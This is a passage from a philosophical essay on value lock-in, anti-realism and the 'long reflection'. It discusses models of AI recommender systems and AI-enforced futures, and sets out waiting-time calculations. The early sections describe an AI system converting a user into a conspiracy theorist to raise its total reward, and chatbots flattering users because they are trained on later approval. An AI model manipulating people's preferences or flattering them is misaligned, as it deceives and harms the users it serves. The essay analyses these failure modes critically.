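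In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function can change because it depends on θ (theta), the person's "cognitive state". This covers anything that affects how they judge outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can alter θ as well as the rest of the world, so to add up a total score, a designer has to choose which θ to use when scoring each step.

Their main example is Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob scores this at −100 at first, but once converted he scores each further video at 100. Suppose the system tries to maximize the total of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, influencing him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. A system that looks at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he would have hated the idea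 at the start.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", where the system keeps serving those preferences even if he later has good reason to change his mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the videos and, if he recovers, try to convert him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because someone the system has kept in one state may ask to stay there. This locks in one user's preferences rather than a society's values, but MacAskill's constitution-enforcing AGI would work in much the same way.

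Serving a person's initial preferences does not always preserve them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry, and once he is a poet he will hate it. The system will then keep him writing to satisfy a wish he no longer has.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

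| Objective | Which preferences score each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Often rewards influence, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Reward lock-in, or unwanted change, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on helping people improve |
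| Constrained real-time reward | Those of the moment, but the system must leave their development unaffected | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, with no regard for later steps | Can still reward influence, as when clickbait wins attention now and loses trust later |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the system can still move people away from it |
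| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Final reward is a mathematical version of the test of whether people approve afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think a common way of training chatbots resembles it, because people rate the chatbot's answers after reading them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious about influence that people might object to. It permits a policy only if, under every θ the person could reach, the policy's expected value is at least as high as that of the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved under one θ without becoming worse under another. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes, because his two possible selves disagree about the videos.

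An anti-realist can object that this gives too many possible selves a veto. Ben could become a cult member if the wrong people influenced him, but he has no reason to let that possible self block a philosophy course he now wants to take.

Carroll and colleagues also found that the mathematics of Bob's case could describe influence that seems desirable. The numbers could stay the same if the videos were therapy sessions, which a depressed man dreads beforehand and is glad of later. This suggests that no formula using only these scores can distinguish good influence from bad.

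As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, a person in their model cannot directly score the change from one θ to another. She can only score outcomes in ways that happen to favour or discourage the influence. Ben's wish to grow is a preference about such changes, since he would accept new values from an argument but reject the same values from a drug. The failure of all eight objectives therefore does not show that someone with preferences like his has no basis for accepting some changes in his values and rejecting others.

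### Later approval with limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build preferences about change into the design of an AI system. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that respect five constraints, which they call meta-preferences.

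The constraint closest to endorsed reflection is "reflective endorsement". It sets a limit on how much the person, judging the whole course of events by the preferences she has at the end, would rather it had gone differently. By itself, this is no improvement on approval afterwards, since neither Bob the conspiracy theorist nor the altruist who has finished the novel has any complaints.

The other four constraints have to exclude such cases.

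- **Bounded influence** compares the person's preferences with those she would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It limits both the total difference and how fast it can grow.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the system to make people's factual errors worse, on average, where those errors affect what they want.
- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
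- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Together these would often protect Bob, because conspiracy videos spread false beliefs and change him quickly. They protect less well against the novel, because it contains no factual errors and an egoist may have fewer inner conflicts than an altruist who keeps failing to live up to her ideals. The limit on influence could stop the novel from converting her in a weekend, but it might allow ten milder novels over ten years if the total change stayed within the limit. It would also restrict an equally large change from egoism to altruism, because it measures how far a person has moved from the baseline, not whether she has moved in a way she accepts.

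So the proposal only partly escapes the objection that later approval is easy to produce. It restricts the ways of producing approval, but the restrictions then largely determine which changes count as acceptable, and someone has to decide how strict they should be. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment is "underdetermined without further normative commitments" about which changes count as improvements, and they leave the baseline and the limits for others to choose. They also note that a baseline of non-intervention suits people whose lives are going reasonably well, but not someone whose preferences are already developing under addiction or discrimination.

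An anti-realist who wants to grow can supply some of those commitments from her own meta-preferences. Ben could ask for a generous limit on changes from arguments he has had time to check, and a strict one on changes from anything resembling the bliss machine. He could add an exception for sympathies like Huck's, if he gets to know the people concerned. A zealot would set every limit at zero. Neither Ben nor the zealot has found a test that everyone must accept, but the existence of such a test is not part of premise 1.

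Ben's preferences may still not cover the novel. He dislikes where it leads, but if he rejects every book for that reason, he is no longer open to changing his mind. If he reads it, he risks becoming someone he would now despise. He may simply have to decide how far to trust the novel, as with Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self. Ben decides only for himself, but a leader who sets the limits for a whole society decides for people whose wishes about change may differ greatly from hers.

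## Whether the wish to grow covers other people and later generations

Ben's wish to grow is about his own values. He wants them to change through reflection he accepts, and he wants the future to follow the values he ends up with. He can want both without caring whether anyone else's values change or whether his descendants will agree with him.

An anti-realist could therefore fully satisfy her growth meta-preference by fixing the future to follow her own reflection alone. Suppose Ben tells the machines to enforce whatever values he reaches by endorsed reflection and to ignore everyone else's conclusions. He could keep reading his critics, and whenever he changed his mind, the machines would enforce his new values. This is still value lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, because only values Ben might reach could ever be enforced. The arrangement could continue after his death.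 In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If that Stalin sincerely wished to grow, his regime could satisfy the wish for millions of years.

### What Ben's scores left out

Openness was worth 9.4 to Ben on the assumption that the future would follow his values if they changed. But if he leaves the future open to everyone, it will follow whatever values society reaches. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society reaches the values he would have reached himself, which is worth 9.4 to him on average, and a 50% chance that it reaches values he would reject even after reflection. If he gives 2 to a future under values he would reject, openness to everyone is worth:

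0.5 × 9.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.7

That is less than the 7.6 he would get by locking in his present values. Openness to everyone beats that lock-in only if he thinks the chance of agreement is above about 76%. Even then, he would do better by fixing the future to follow his reflection alone, which is still worth 9.4.

Ben does need other people, because critics can show him things he would have missed. But he needs them only as advisers, so he could let them argue freely and still keep the final decision for himself. The main risk is that people tend to flatter a man with that much power, which might make his reflection worse.

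### If small differences in values matter a great deal

The 50% figure was invented, and Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* gives some reasons to fear that the real one is lower. It examines an argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI system with slightly wrong values could produce a nearly worthless future. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary cases and disagree wildly about extreme ones. If a very powerful agent searches every possible arrangement of matter and chooses the one that scores highest on a slightly wrong measure, that arrangement may be no better by the right measure than one picked at random. Carlsmith calls any such worthless result "paperclips", and agents who would bring it about "paperclippers".

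This argument also applies to people. Yudkowsky thinks people would lose almost everything of value if they never got bored and so repeated one perfect experience forever, or if they spent their lives in machines that gave them pleasant illusions. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with futures like these. If they still would be after reflection, they are paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standards. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

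Reflection might lead people to similar values, since they have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking, and may be much closer to each other than to any AI system. But Carlsmith calls strong convergence a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and anti-realism makes it harder to take for granted. If someone has a false belief about the world, her predictions may turn out wrong, but nothing comparable corrects her values. Only consistency and her starting point guide her reflection, and people have different starting points.

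The same reasoning counts against trusting one's own later self. A book, a love affair or indigestion might slightly alter Ben's values, and if slight differences are disastrous, he should not want the altered Ben to rule either. Carlsmith follows this logic to the point where someone trusts only "this precise person-moment" with the future. Ben would then have to choose as Ann does. If he rejects that conclusion because he accepts the process that would change him, he can't dismiss other people just because their values would differ from his, and he also has to ask how they reached those values.

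Carlsmith does not hold this view. He thinks many people, even with absolute power, would create a future much better than one full of paperclips, and that much of the problem comes from imagining anyone with absolute power. People with different values manage to live together partly because laws, rivals and other checks keep any of them from gaining such power. One reader of the essay objected that if adding agents with different values were bad for everyone else, ordinary population growth would be bad too, since each new person reduces everyone else's share of power. The reader doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion.

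A balance of power protects Ben from other people's values, so he has good reason to want one if he might lose a struggle for control. A leader who has already won gains much less from it.

### Wanting other people to think for themselves

Ben might also want to live in a world where people work out their values for themselves. That would be a first-order value, and premise 1 would give him a reason to act on it.

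The wish would have to be strong. In the example above, openness to everyone was worth 5.7 and Ben's own reflection 9.4, so to prefer openness he would have to give avoiding imposing his conclusions on everyone a weight of more than 3.7 points out of 10. Some people may care that much, but a mild liking for independent minds would not be enough.

The wish would also have to include wanting other people's thinking to affect the future. Everyone could think freely in a world where their conclusions had no effect on what the machines did. Ben has a reason for openness only if he wants other people to influence the future even when they reach values he dislikes.

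If Ben values growth wherever it happens, he should care about other people's growth too. But if he just wants to grow himself, he can be indifferent to theirs without contradicting himself, just as a man can want his own marriage to last without wanting every marriage to last.

### Compromise and fairness

Other people have wishes like Ben's, and they can't all have a future guided only by their own reflection. Suppose Ben and a rival each have an even chance of winning sole control, and Ben would score the rival's victory at 2. The contest is worth 5.7 to him on average. A deal in which each controls part of the future might be worth 8, because he could do most of what he cares about with his share, so he should take it.

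But if Ben had a 90% chance of winning, the contest would be worth about 8.7 and he should refuse. The leader of a dominant state has even less reason to bargain, and people who don't yet exist have nothing to bargain with. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think that partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise is a more plausible route to a very good future than full agreement. They also warn that a group could extort a larger share by threatening to create whatever the others most hate.

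Ben may care about fairness as well as winning. He would resent a stranger who locked in a future based on her own reflection, so he may not want to do the same to others. That gives him a reason to share control even if he is certain to win. But this reason doesn't favour growth in particular, because a fair compromise has to include people who don't want their values to change. The woman who says her great-grandmother's prayers would have as good a claim to part of the future as Ben, and she might use her part to keep the prayers going.

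### Later selves and other people

Parfit's work on personal identity suggests another way to extend Ben's wish. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer in fifty years. The boy's attitude to the man he will become is rather like his attitude to his friends' elderly parents. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, because neither can vote or defend their interests now, and concludes that people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.

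Parfit compares a person's later self to another person in order to protect later selves, but someone could also use the comparison to argue for trusting other people. Ben is willing to let the future follow the values he will hold at eighty, when he may share few of his current beliefs and remember little of his youth. If Ben at eighty is in some ways like another person, perhaps Ben should be willing to trust his granddaughter too.

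The comparison alone can't support this much. Parfit pointed out in 1973 that two relations can be similar in form without being morally equivalent. For example, we can sensibly ask whether we deserve punishment for our earlier selves' crimes, even if it makes no sense to think we deserve it for our parents' crimes. Ben can likewise say that the eighty-year-old man will have developed from him in a way that no one else will.

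The comparison could also make Ben care less about his later self, rather than more about other people. Parfit argues that it is not irrational to care less about one's distant future when the psychological connections to it are weaker. If caring less lowered Ben's score for a future under his own changed values from 8 to 2, his own reflection would be worth 7.6, the same as lock-in, and he would no longer have a reason to keep even his own values open.

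### Choosing the values of the next generation

Ben might care about his descendants for their own sake. What this implies depends partly on how much power he has over them. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that could choose the values of everyone who came after it. Every generation has some influence over the next, and limits the influence of earlier ones by rebelling against tradition. But "one dominant age" might throw off its ancestors' values and master human nature through selective breeding and applied psychology. A few hundred "conditioners" in that age would then decide what billions of later people cared about, including how they used any wonderful machines they had.

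C. S. Lewis was a moral realist, and he thought this made a great difference to how one generation may teach another. A Roman father who believes it really is sweet and fitting to die for one's country passes on what he takes to be a truth that binds him too. Lewis compares such teachers to "old birds teaching young birds to fly". A father who doesn't believe it, but finds it useful for his son to believe it, is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes young birds for purposes they know nothing about.

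The conditioners do not believe in any truth of this kind. They might say that they will give later people what most people like. C. S. Lewis replies that people do not all like the same things, and that the conditioners would need some reason to care what posterity likes. They know what causes people to care about posterity and could stop it. He thinks only their strongest impulse would be left to guide them.

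In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith replies on behalf of anti-realists that someone who could make herself love cruelty instead of joy can refuse, because she loves joy and doesn't want a crueller world. She can use her current values to judge a proposal to change them. A leader who cares about her great-grandchildren can reason the same way and go on caring about them. But neither Carlsmith nor premise 1 gives a leader who never cared about her great-grandchildren a reason to do so.

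Carlsmith also distinguishes between changing someone's values and choosing who will exist. If you break into a sleeping woman's house and alter her brain so that she loves joy instead of paperclips, you override what she wanted. If you create a man who loves joy when you could have created a woman who loved paperclips, you override nobody's wishes, and the man may be delighted to exist. He is also no less free because you knew what he would choose. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because you would pursue your present goals, you would still be as free as before to quit your job.

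This reply makes it harder to base openness on concern for descendants. The leader could fill the future with people who shared her values and were glad of it, and she might not have wronged any of them. Carlsmith still thinks such power can be tyrannical, and gives the example of a dictator who populates the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Since the people in that future are happy and don't want a different one, an anti-realist can object to it only if she cares about something further, such as whether they could ever have come to disagree.

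Parents can't solve the problem by allowing only influences that the child would accept. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether to teach a child to share, in case the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who condemned altruism. A very young child probably has no such settled values, and we can ask whether someone would accept a change in their values only if they already have a point of view from which to judge it. If the parents stand back, accidents and other people will shape the child instead. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that these influences are always more legitimate than the parents' own. He still wants humanity to become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its descendants.

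In the Forethought essay, MacAskill worries that people could choose the values of later generations. Values have changed through history partly because children don't simply inherit their parents' values. After AGI, most new beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal, but even without a dictator, each generation could build the moral views of its time into the next. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way, so people could lose it by designing their successors to agree with them.

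An anti-realist can't assume that such changes are progress, but Ben has reason to worry about losing them. If people rarely revise their deepest values after a certain age, he may never reach some of the values he would accept, while a younger person who starts without his habits might reach them. He would then need new people to help him grow. He still wouldn't need to give them control, since he could consider their conclusions and keep the ones that persuaded him.

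### What parents want for their children

If parents could choose their children's values, the result would depend on what parents want. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* draws on a 2022 survey that asked 3,757 American parents with children under 18 how important various outcomes were to them for their children as adults. Writing for Lifeway Research, Aaron Earls lists several of the results.

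| What parents hope for in their children as adults | Parents who called it extremely or very important |
|---|---|
| Being honest and ethical | 94% |
| Being hardworking | 88% |
| Helping others in need | 81% |
| Accepting people who are different from them | 80% |
| Having similar religious beliefs to the parent's | 35% |
| Having similar political beliefs to the parent's | 16% |

If these parents could design their children, nearly all might make honesty permanent, while most might leave religion and politics open. But parents differ widely on religion. According to Pew Research Center's *70% of White evangelical parents say it’s very important that their kids*, only 8% of parents with no religious affiliation thought it extremely or very important for their children to share their religious views. Among parents who attended services at least weekly, 76% did, compared with 21% of those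 who attended less often.

These figures are weak evidence that parents want their children's values to develop. A father who says it isn't very important that his daughter share his politics may be indifferent, or may expect her to share them anyway. That expectation would often be right. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 1,811 pairs of parents and teenagers, 81% of Republican parents and 89% of Democratic parents had teenagers who supported or leaned towards the same party. Parents can also want their children to accept people who are different without wanting the children themselves to be different.

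Parents can pass on their religion without caring much about doing so. In the same survey, 80% of evangelical parents had evangelical teenagers, and 86% of parents with no religion had teenagers with none. Some people later move away from what they were taught. In a 2015 survey of adults raised in a single religion or in none, 79% of those raised Protestant were still Protestant, while 62% of those raised Catholic were still Catholic and 62% of those raised without a religion still had none. MacAskill fears that design could prevent changes like these.

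Another survey question bears more directly on whether parents want change between generations. Pew Research Center found that 44% of parents were trying to raise their children differently from how they were raised, and 43% similarly. When asked to explain, 63% of those raising their children similarly mentioned values or religion, but only 13% of those raising them differently did. Parents seem much more willing to abandon the methods they were raised with than the values. Those who do want to change the values they grew up with may just want to pass on the ones they have now.

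None of these questions covered how parents would feel about a grandchild who, after careful thought, rejected something the parents cared about deeply. A parent's answer might depend on whether the grandchild had become more or less generous than the parent.

### Being surpassed

Some parents hope their children will become better people than they are. For a realist, this hope can mean that the children may see moral truths their parents never will. An anti-realist has to mean something else by it, and C. S. Lewis's example of a Roman father can illustrate what that might be.

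The father might hope that his son will be braver than he was. He is then judging the son by standards he already has, as Nadia does when she wants to tell fewer lies. Lock-in would not frustrate this hope, because if the father could design his son, he could make him permanently brave.

But suppose the son goes to war and decides that there is nothing sweet about dying for Rome. By the father's present standards, the son has become worse. The father could still say that his son has surpassed him if he thinks he would agree after seeing what his son saw. The son has then just arrived earlier at a view the father would have reached through his own reflection. The father can welcome this without wanting his son to decide anything for himself, and machines that followed the father's reflection alone would eventually reach the same view.

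The father might instead be proud that his son thought the question through, even though he would never agree with his son's answer. His wish is then for someone else's growth. "Surpassing" is an odd word for the result, because the father admires his son for having a mind of his own but still thinks he is wrong about Rome.

A parent can feel all three about the same child. But only a parent who would welcome some values he could never come to share has a reason to leave the next generation's values outside his control.

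## How long a delay present preferences support

Someone who decides not to lock in her values today still has to decide how long to wait. The people who propose the longest delays want humanity to have time to work out what is right. Someone who acts only on her present preferences may have reason to wait for a much shorter time.

### Ten thousand years of debate

In the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill sketched the long reflection, in which perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. They would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and they would be far more intelligent and better informed than people today. In the meantime they would not settle other stars or commit civilisation to one path. Since humanity or its successors might last for billions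 of years, MacAskill compared this period to the few minutes a person should spend thinking about her values before choosing a career. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is closer to seven hours of an eighty-year life, which is still short.

Others have proposed very different lengths. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary with estimates from "centuries (or more)", in a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, to perhaps a million years, in another 2018 interview with MacAskill. By 2022 MacAskill was writing of "many centuries". In a reply to Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said the reflection should ideally take thousands of years, and at most millions, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable part of its future. He also said he meant it to happen before anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more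 capable than people.

These lengths depend on the future being so large that even a long wait uses up little of it, and on there being something important to find out. An anti-realist can accept the first point but has to reinterpret the second. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that she can replace the realist's idea of the correct moral view with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection.

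An anti-realist's wish to learn and grow gives her reason to investigate what she would later prefer, but it doesn't make the answer as important to her as moral truth is to some realists. A realist who cares about moral truth above everything else might accept almost any delay. The anti-realist has reason to delay lock-in only as long as her present concern for those later preferences outweighs what she loses by waiting.

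### A model of waiting

A simple model shows what her answer depends on. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of the numbers in it. Suppose a person can choose when to fix the values that will govern the future. Judged by her present preferences, fixing them after T years is worth:

e^(−hT) × [B + G(1 − e^(−kT))]

- **B** is how much she values a future under her present values.
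- **G** is the most that endorsed reflection could add to this.
- **k** is the speed of reflection. If k is 0.05, half of the possible gain arrives in the first 14 years and 95% of it within 60.
- **h** is the share of the value that she loses with each year of waiting, through impatience and through the risk that something corrupts society's values.

The part in square brackets rises quickly at first and then levels off, while the part in front of it keeps falling. At the start, a year of waiting gains her about Gk and loses her about hB, so waiting is worthwhile only if Gk is greater than hB. If it is, the best delay is:

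T = (1/k) × ln[G(h + k) / (h(B + G))]

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The table sets B at 1.

| Most that reflection can add (G) | Speed of reflection (k) | Yearly loss (h) | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 57 years |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 14 years |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 6 years |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3 years |

In Ben's earlier scores, lock-in was worth 7.6 and openness added 1.8, so G is about 0.24 when B is 1. At the slower speed of reflection, his best delay is about 46 years if the yearly loss is 0.1% and 3 years if it is 1%.

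The exact length of the delay often makes little difference. In the first row, for example, the value of any delay between 30 and 100 years is within about 3% of the value of the best one.

If B and G both become a billion times larger, the best delay stays the same, because what she could lose grows in the same proportion as what she could gain. The size of the future affects the best delay only indirectly, through h. If civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, waiting 10,000 years uses up only a hundred-thousandth of that time. But a large future does not make her less impatient or corruption less likely.

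In this model the best delay is also shorter than 1/h years, so someone who loses 1% a year should never wait more than a century, however much reflection could add. When G is 0.5, the best delay can be 10,000 years only if the yearly loss is below about 1 in 70,000. Even at that rate, reflection would have to be so slow that half of its benefit took about 8,000 years to arrive. MacAskill's condition that humanity should first make itself safe is therefore essential to his proposal. Even in a safe world, someone slightly impatient would want to stop much sooner.

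### Impatience and lost resources

How impatient people should be depends partly on what they miss by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. In his simplest model, launching it successfully raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. He concludes that people should typically wait less than ten years for safety research to make a launch less dangerous, unless the initial danger is very high and safety research makes slow progress.

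Bostrom's model is about avoiding catastrophe rather than improving values, but its structure is similar. He finds that safety progress favours an early launch both when it is very fast, because waiting soon becomes unnecessary, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The same is true of reflection. With G at 0.5 and a yearly loss of 1%, no speed of reflection supports a delay of much more than 14 years.

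Bostrom's figures count strongly against a long reflection before superintelligence, such as the one Ord proposes, at least for people who mainly want longer lives for themselves and their families. Ord would reply that society could develop narrower and safer tools in the meantime, some of which might cure diseases. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he did not endorse this focus on existing people, all things considered, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

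Some of Bostrom's calculations also discount later years of life, at a middle rate of 3% a year. If the person in the model above applied that rate to everything she valued, she would not wait at all in any of the cases with the slower speed of reflection. But this exaggerates what she loses by waiting, because people can live well while they reflect. A commenter on Dai's post suggests that society could start with changes that hardly anyone thinks wrong, such as ending poverty. The person in the model should count as a loss only the benefits that have to wait until she fixes her values.

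Waiting also loses resources, because humanity could be using the energy of other stars in the meantime. In the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant uses Bostrom's work on this "astronomical waste" to argue for patience. The participant reasons that if it is worth spending millennia to reduce the risk of permanent disaster by a couple of percentage points, then a wise society would also wait millennia before launching a superintelligence with the values of 2025, which could also be a disaster by the standards of later people. An anti-realist can accept this reasoning only if she already cares about those later standards. Ann does not, so for her the lost resources are a small loss with no benefit in return.

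### Faster reflection with AI

Faster reflection can shorten the best delay, but it also gives more people a reason to wait. If AI systems made reflection ten times faster, the best delay in the second row of the table would fall from 14 years to 6. The person in the third row, who otherwise has no reason to wait, would have reason to wait 3 years.

Dai doubts that AI would help enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, overestimate their ability, care a great deal about status, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. He lists these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with AI's help. His preferred "long self-correction" would be a slow attempt to fix them, and he accepts that it might fail.

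How much AI could shorten the delay also depends on what a person wants when he wishes to grow. If Ben just wants the future to follow the values he would reach, he might accept a reliable forecast of them instead of going through the change. If he wants to go through it himself, he can't do so much faster than he can read, talk and live.

Dai and Ord also disagree about when waiting is most dangerous. Ord would remove the main threats first and then reflect. Dai thinks people's flaws could send the process off course early on, so humanity could not be secure until the self-correction was mostly complete. If Dai is right, h starts high and falls later. Starting to wait would then be riskier, but anyone who got through the early years would have reason to wait longer than the model suggests.

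### Is moral change a random walk?

The model assumes that reflection helps most in the first few years, but reflection might instead change values at random. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Will MacAskill*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether this made a long reflection dangerous. If moral change is a random walk and present values are a lucky result, another thousand years would probably bring society back towards the average. MacAskill answered that moral change is not generally random, because good arguments have some effect on what people believe, though he thinks the effect is weak.

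The worry is more serious for an anti-realist than for a realist. A realist can hope that today's values are worse than average, in which case random change would probably improve them. But an anti-realist judges change by her current values, so random change will nearly always look like a loss to her.

A weak but steady influence on values can eventually outweigh larger random changes. Suppose chance moves a society's values by about 1 unit a year in either direction, while argument moves them by 0.1 units a year, always in the same direction. Random steps partly cancel out, so their typical total grows only with the square root of time. After one year, chance has moved values about ten times as far as argument has. After 100 years, each has moved them about 10 units. After 10,000 years, argument has moved them 1,000 units and chance only about 100.

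This is the best case I can see for a very long reflection based on present preferences alone. If moral change works this way, a short delay produces mostly noise and the benefits come late. But the case also requires that the person welcome whatever conclusions argument leads to, and that her yearly losses be tiny. Society must also avoid any bad state it can't leave, because later arguments couldn't correct it.

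It is unclear whether argument has had a steady effect in the past. Ord is optimistic because morality has improved so much over three thousand years, even though few people were free to think about it. Another reader of Dai's post thinks technology caused most of the improvement, because machines made slaves less useful to the rich and cameras made it more rewarding to look kind in public. The reader points out that most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. If this reader is right, a society that halted technology to think might see less moral change of the kind Ord admires.

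### Could a society stand still?

Hanson mainly objects that nobody could run a long reflection safely. In a passage quoted in the discussion of his post, he says that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war and pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the reflection might never end.

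Ord calls this a straw man, because he would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. This answers the objection about ordinary change. But someone would still have to stop every country and company from taking those steps for thousands of years, and an authority with that much power could probably do a great deal more. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues against MacAskill that any central power strong enough to organise a long reflection and limit competition between nations might itself cause lock-in.

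Hanson also thinks lock-in is harder than MacAskill does. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software also decays, even though it can in principle last forever. If he is right, the leader of a dominant state has less reason to fear that a rival will lock in worse values while she waits, so she has more reason to wait without building a world government.

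*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a long pause could make people worse at thinking, since war and trade punish those who misunderstand the world. If the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to compete for resources instead of to find out what is right. The essay recommends reflecting while society grows and settles space, rather than beforehand. It acknowledges that MacAskill does not clearly rule out economic growth. It also seems to me to trust competition too much, since war and advertising reward people for spreading falsehoods too. But it shows that the speed of reflection can depend on what society does while it waits.

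According to a comment on the essay, people often become committed altruists out of desperation about the state of the world. In a safe world with no urgent problems, they might form different commitments. A leader whose concern for animals began with a visit to a factory farm might wonder whether she would have developed that concern in such a world.

### When to stop reflecting

Another comment on Dai's post compares reflection to factoring an enormous number. You soon discover that it is divisible by 2 and 7. You search for a hundred years without finding another factor and conclude that there are none, and then someone shows you one. Similarly, even the best way of reflecting you can think of might leave out something crucial.

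A reader replied that a number's factors don't depend on how anyone looks for them, whereas some anti-realists aim for whatever values reflection produces, with no further answer for those values to match. Unlike someone looking for factors, such an anti-realist is therefore done when she no longer wishes to reconsider, though she may still lack a fact that would revive that wish.

The essay that compared moral views to mountains seen through fog gives more practical advice about when to form convictions. Some people have good reason to keep reflecting, perhaps because they have tried to form a view and still feel unsure, or because they suspect that more science and philosophy would change how they see the options. Others have good reason to settle, perhaps because they can't help being convinced and understand rival views well enough to state them as their supporters would. Or they may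 not trust themselves to resist unwanted changes while reflecting, and care too much about their present views to take the risk.

The essay also describes bad reasons for settling early or for delaying. Someone might settle early because she thinks anti-realism means she can't be wrong, or because she thinks a rational person must have a complete and precise set of preferences. Someone else might delay because other people's intuitions differ from hers. Or she might delay because every choice feels slightly arbitrary and she hopes the feeling will pass, though it may never pass if she doesn't practise forming her own views.

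This advice is for individuals, and a leader needs some care in applying it to a society. If Ben settles his own views at fifty, other people can go on reflecting. But if the leader locks in her views once she feels convinced, she also stops everyone else's reflection from affecting the future. If she cares about that, her own conviction is not a good enough reason to lock them in.

### Commitments that expire

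Nobody knows the values of G, k and h, so it would be unwise to choose a single date now. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

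MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. The temporary first agreements made it easier to persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

Rules with expiry dates suit someone who wants to grow but also wants protection in the meantime. She could fix a rule against cruelty to animals for 20 years, go on reflecting, and then decide again with better estimates of what further reflection would add. Deciding only at set intervals need not lose her much. In the first row of the table, keeping the question open for three 20-year terms and then fixing her values is worth almost as much as waiting the ideal 57 years.

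MacAskill also suggests measuring a term by how much computation has taken place instead of by the calendar. This would make sense if AI systems did much of the reflecting, because they might get through centuries' worth of argument in a year. But the term might then end before people who wanted to take part themselves had time to think.

He acknowledges that rival groups might put huge effort into fighting for influence each time an agreement came up for renewal. He also notes that Jefferson's argument that the earth belongs to the living generation would not apply if that generation were immortal. He suspects that in that case, over long enough periods, we should treat a person's later self as if it were someone else.

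### Lock-in escape velocity

Short commitments can also grow into permanent ones. MacAskill imagines a world government that turns ten secure years into twenty more and then forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, the first ten last 10,230 years in total, slightly longer than the reflection he imagined in 2018.

The commitment can also broaden. According to Forethought, a group might at first only secure its own power and later begin to fix particular laws. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to a much more complete lock-in. The people involved might not notice the point of no return, because it could come well before anyone had the technology to make a lock-in last.

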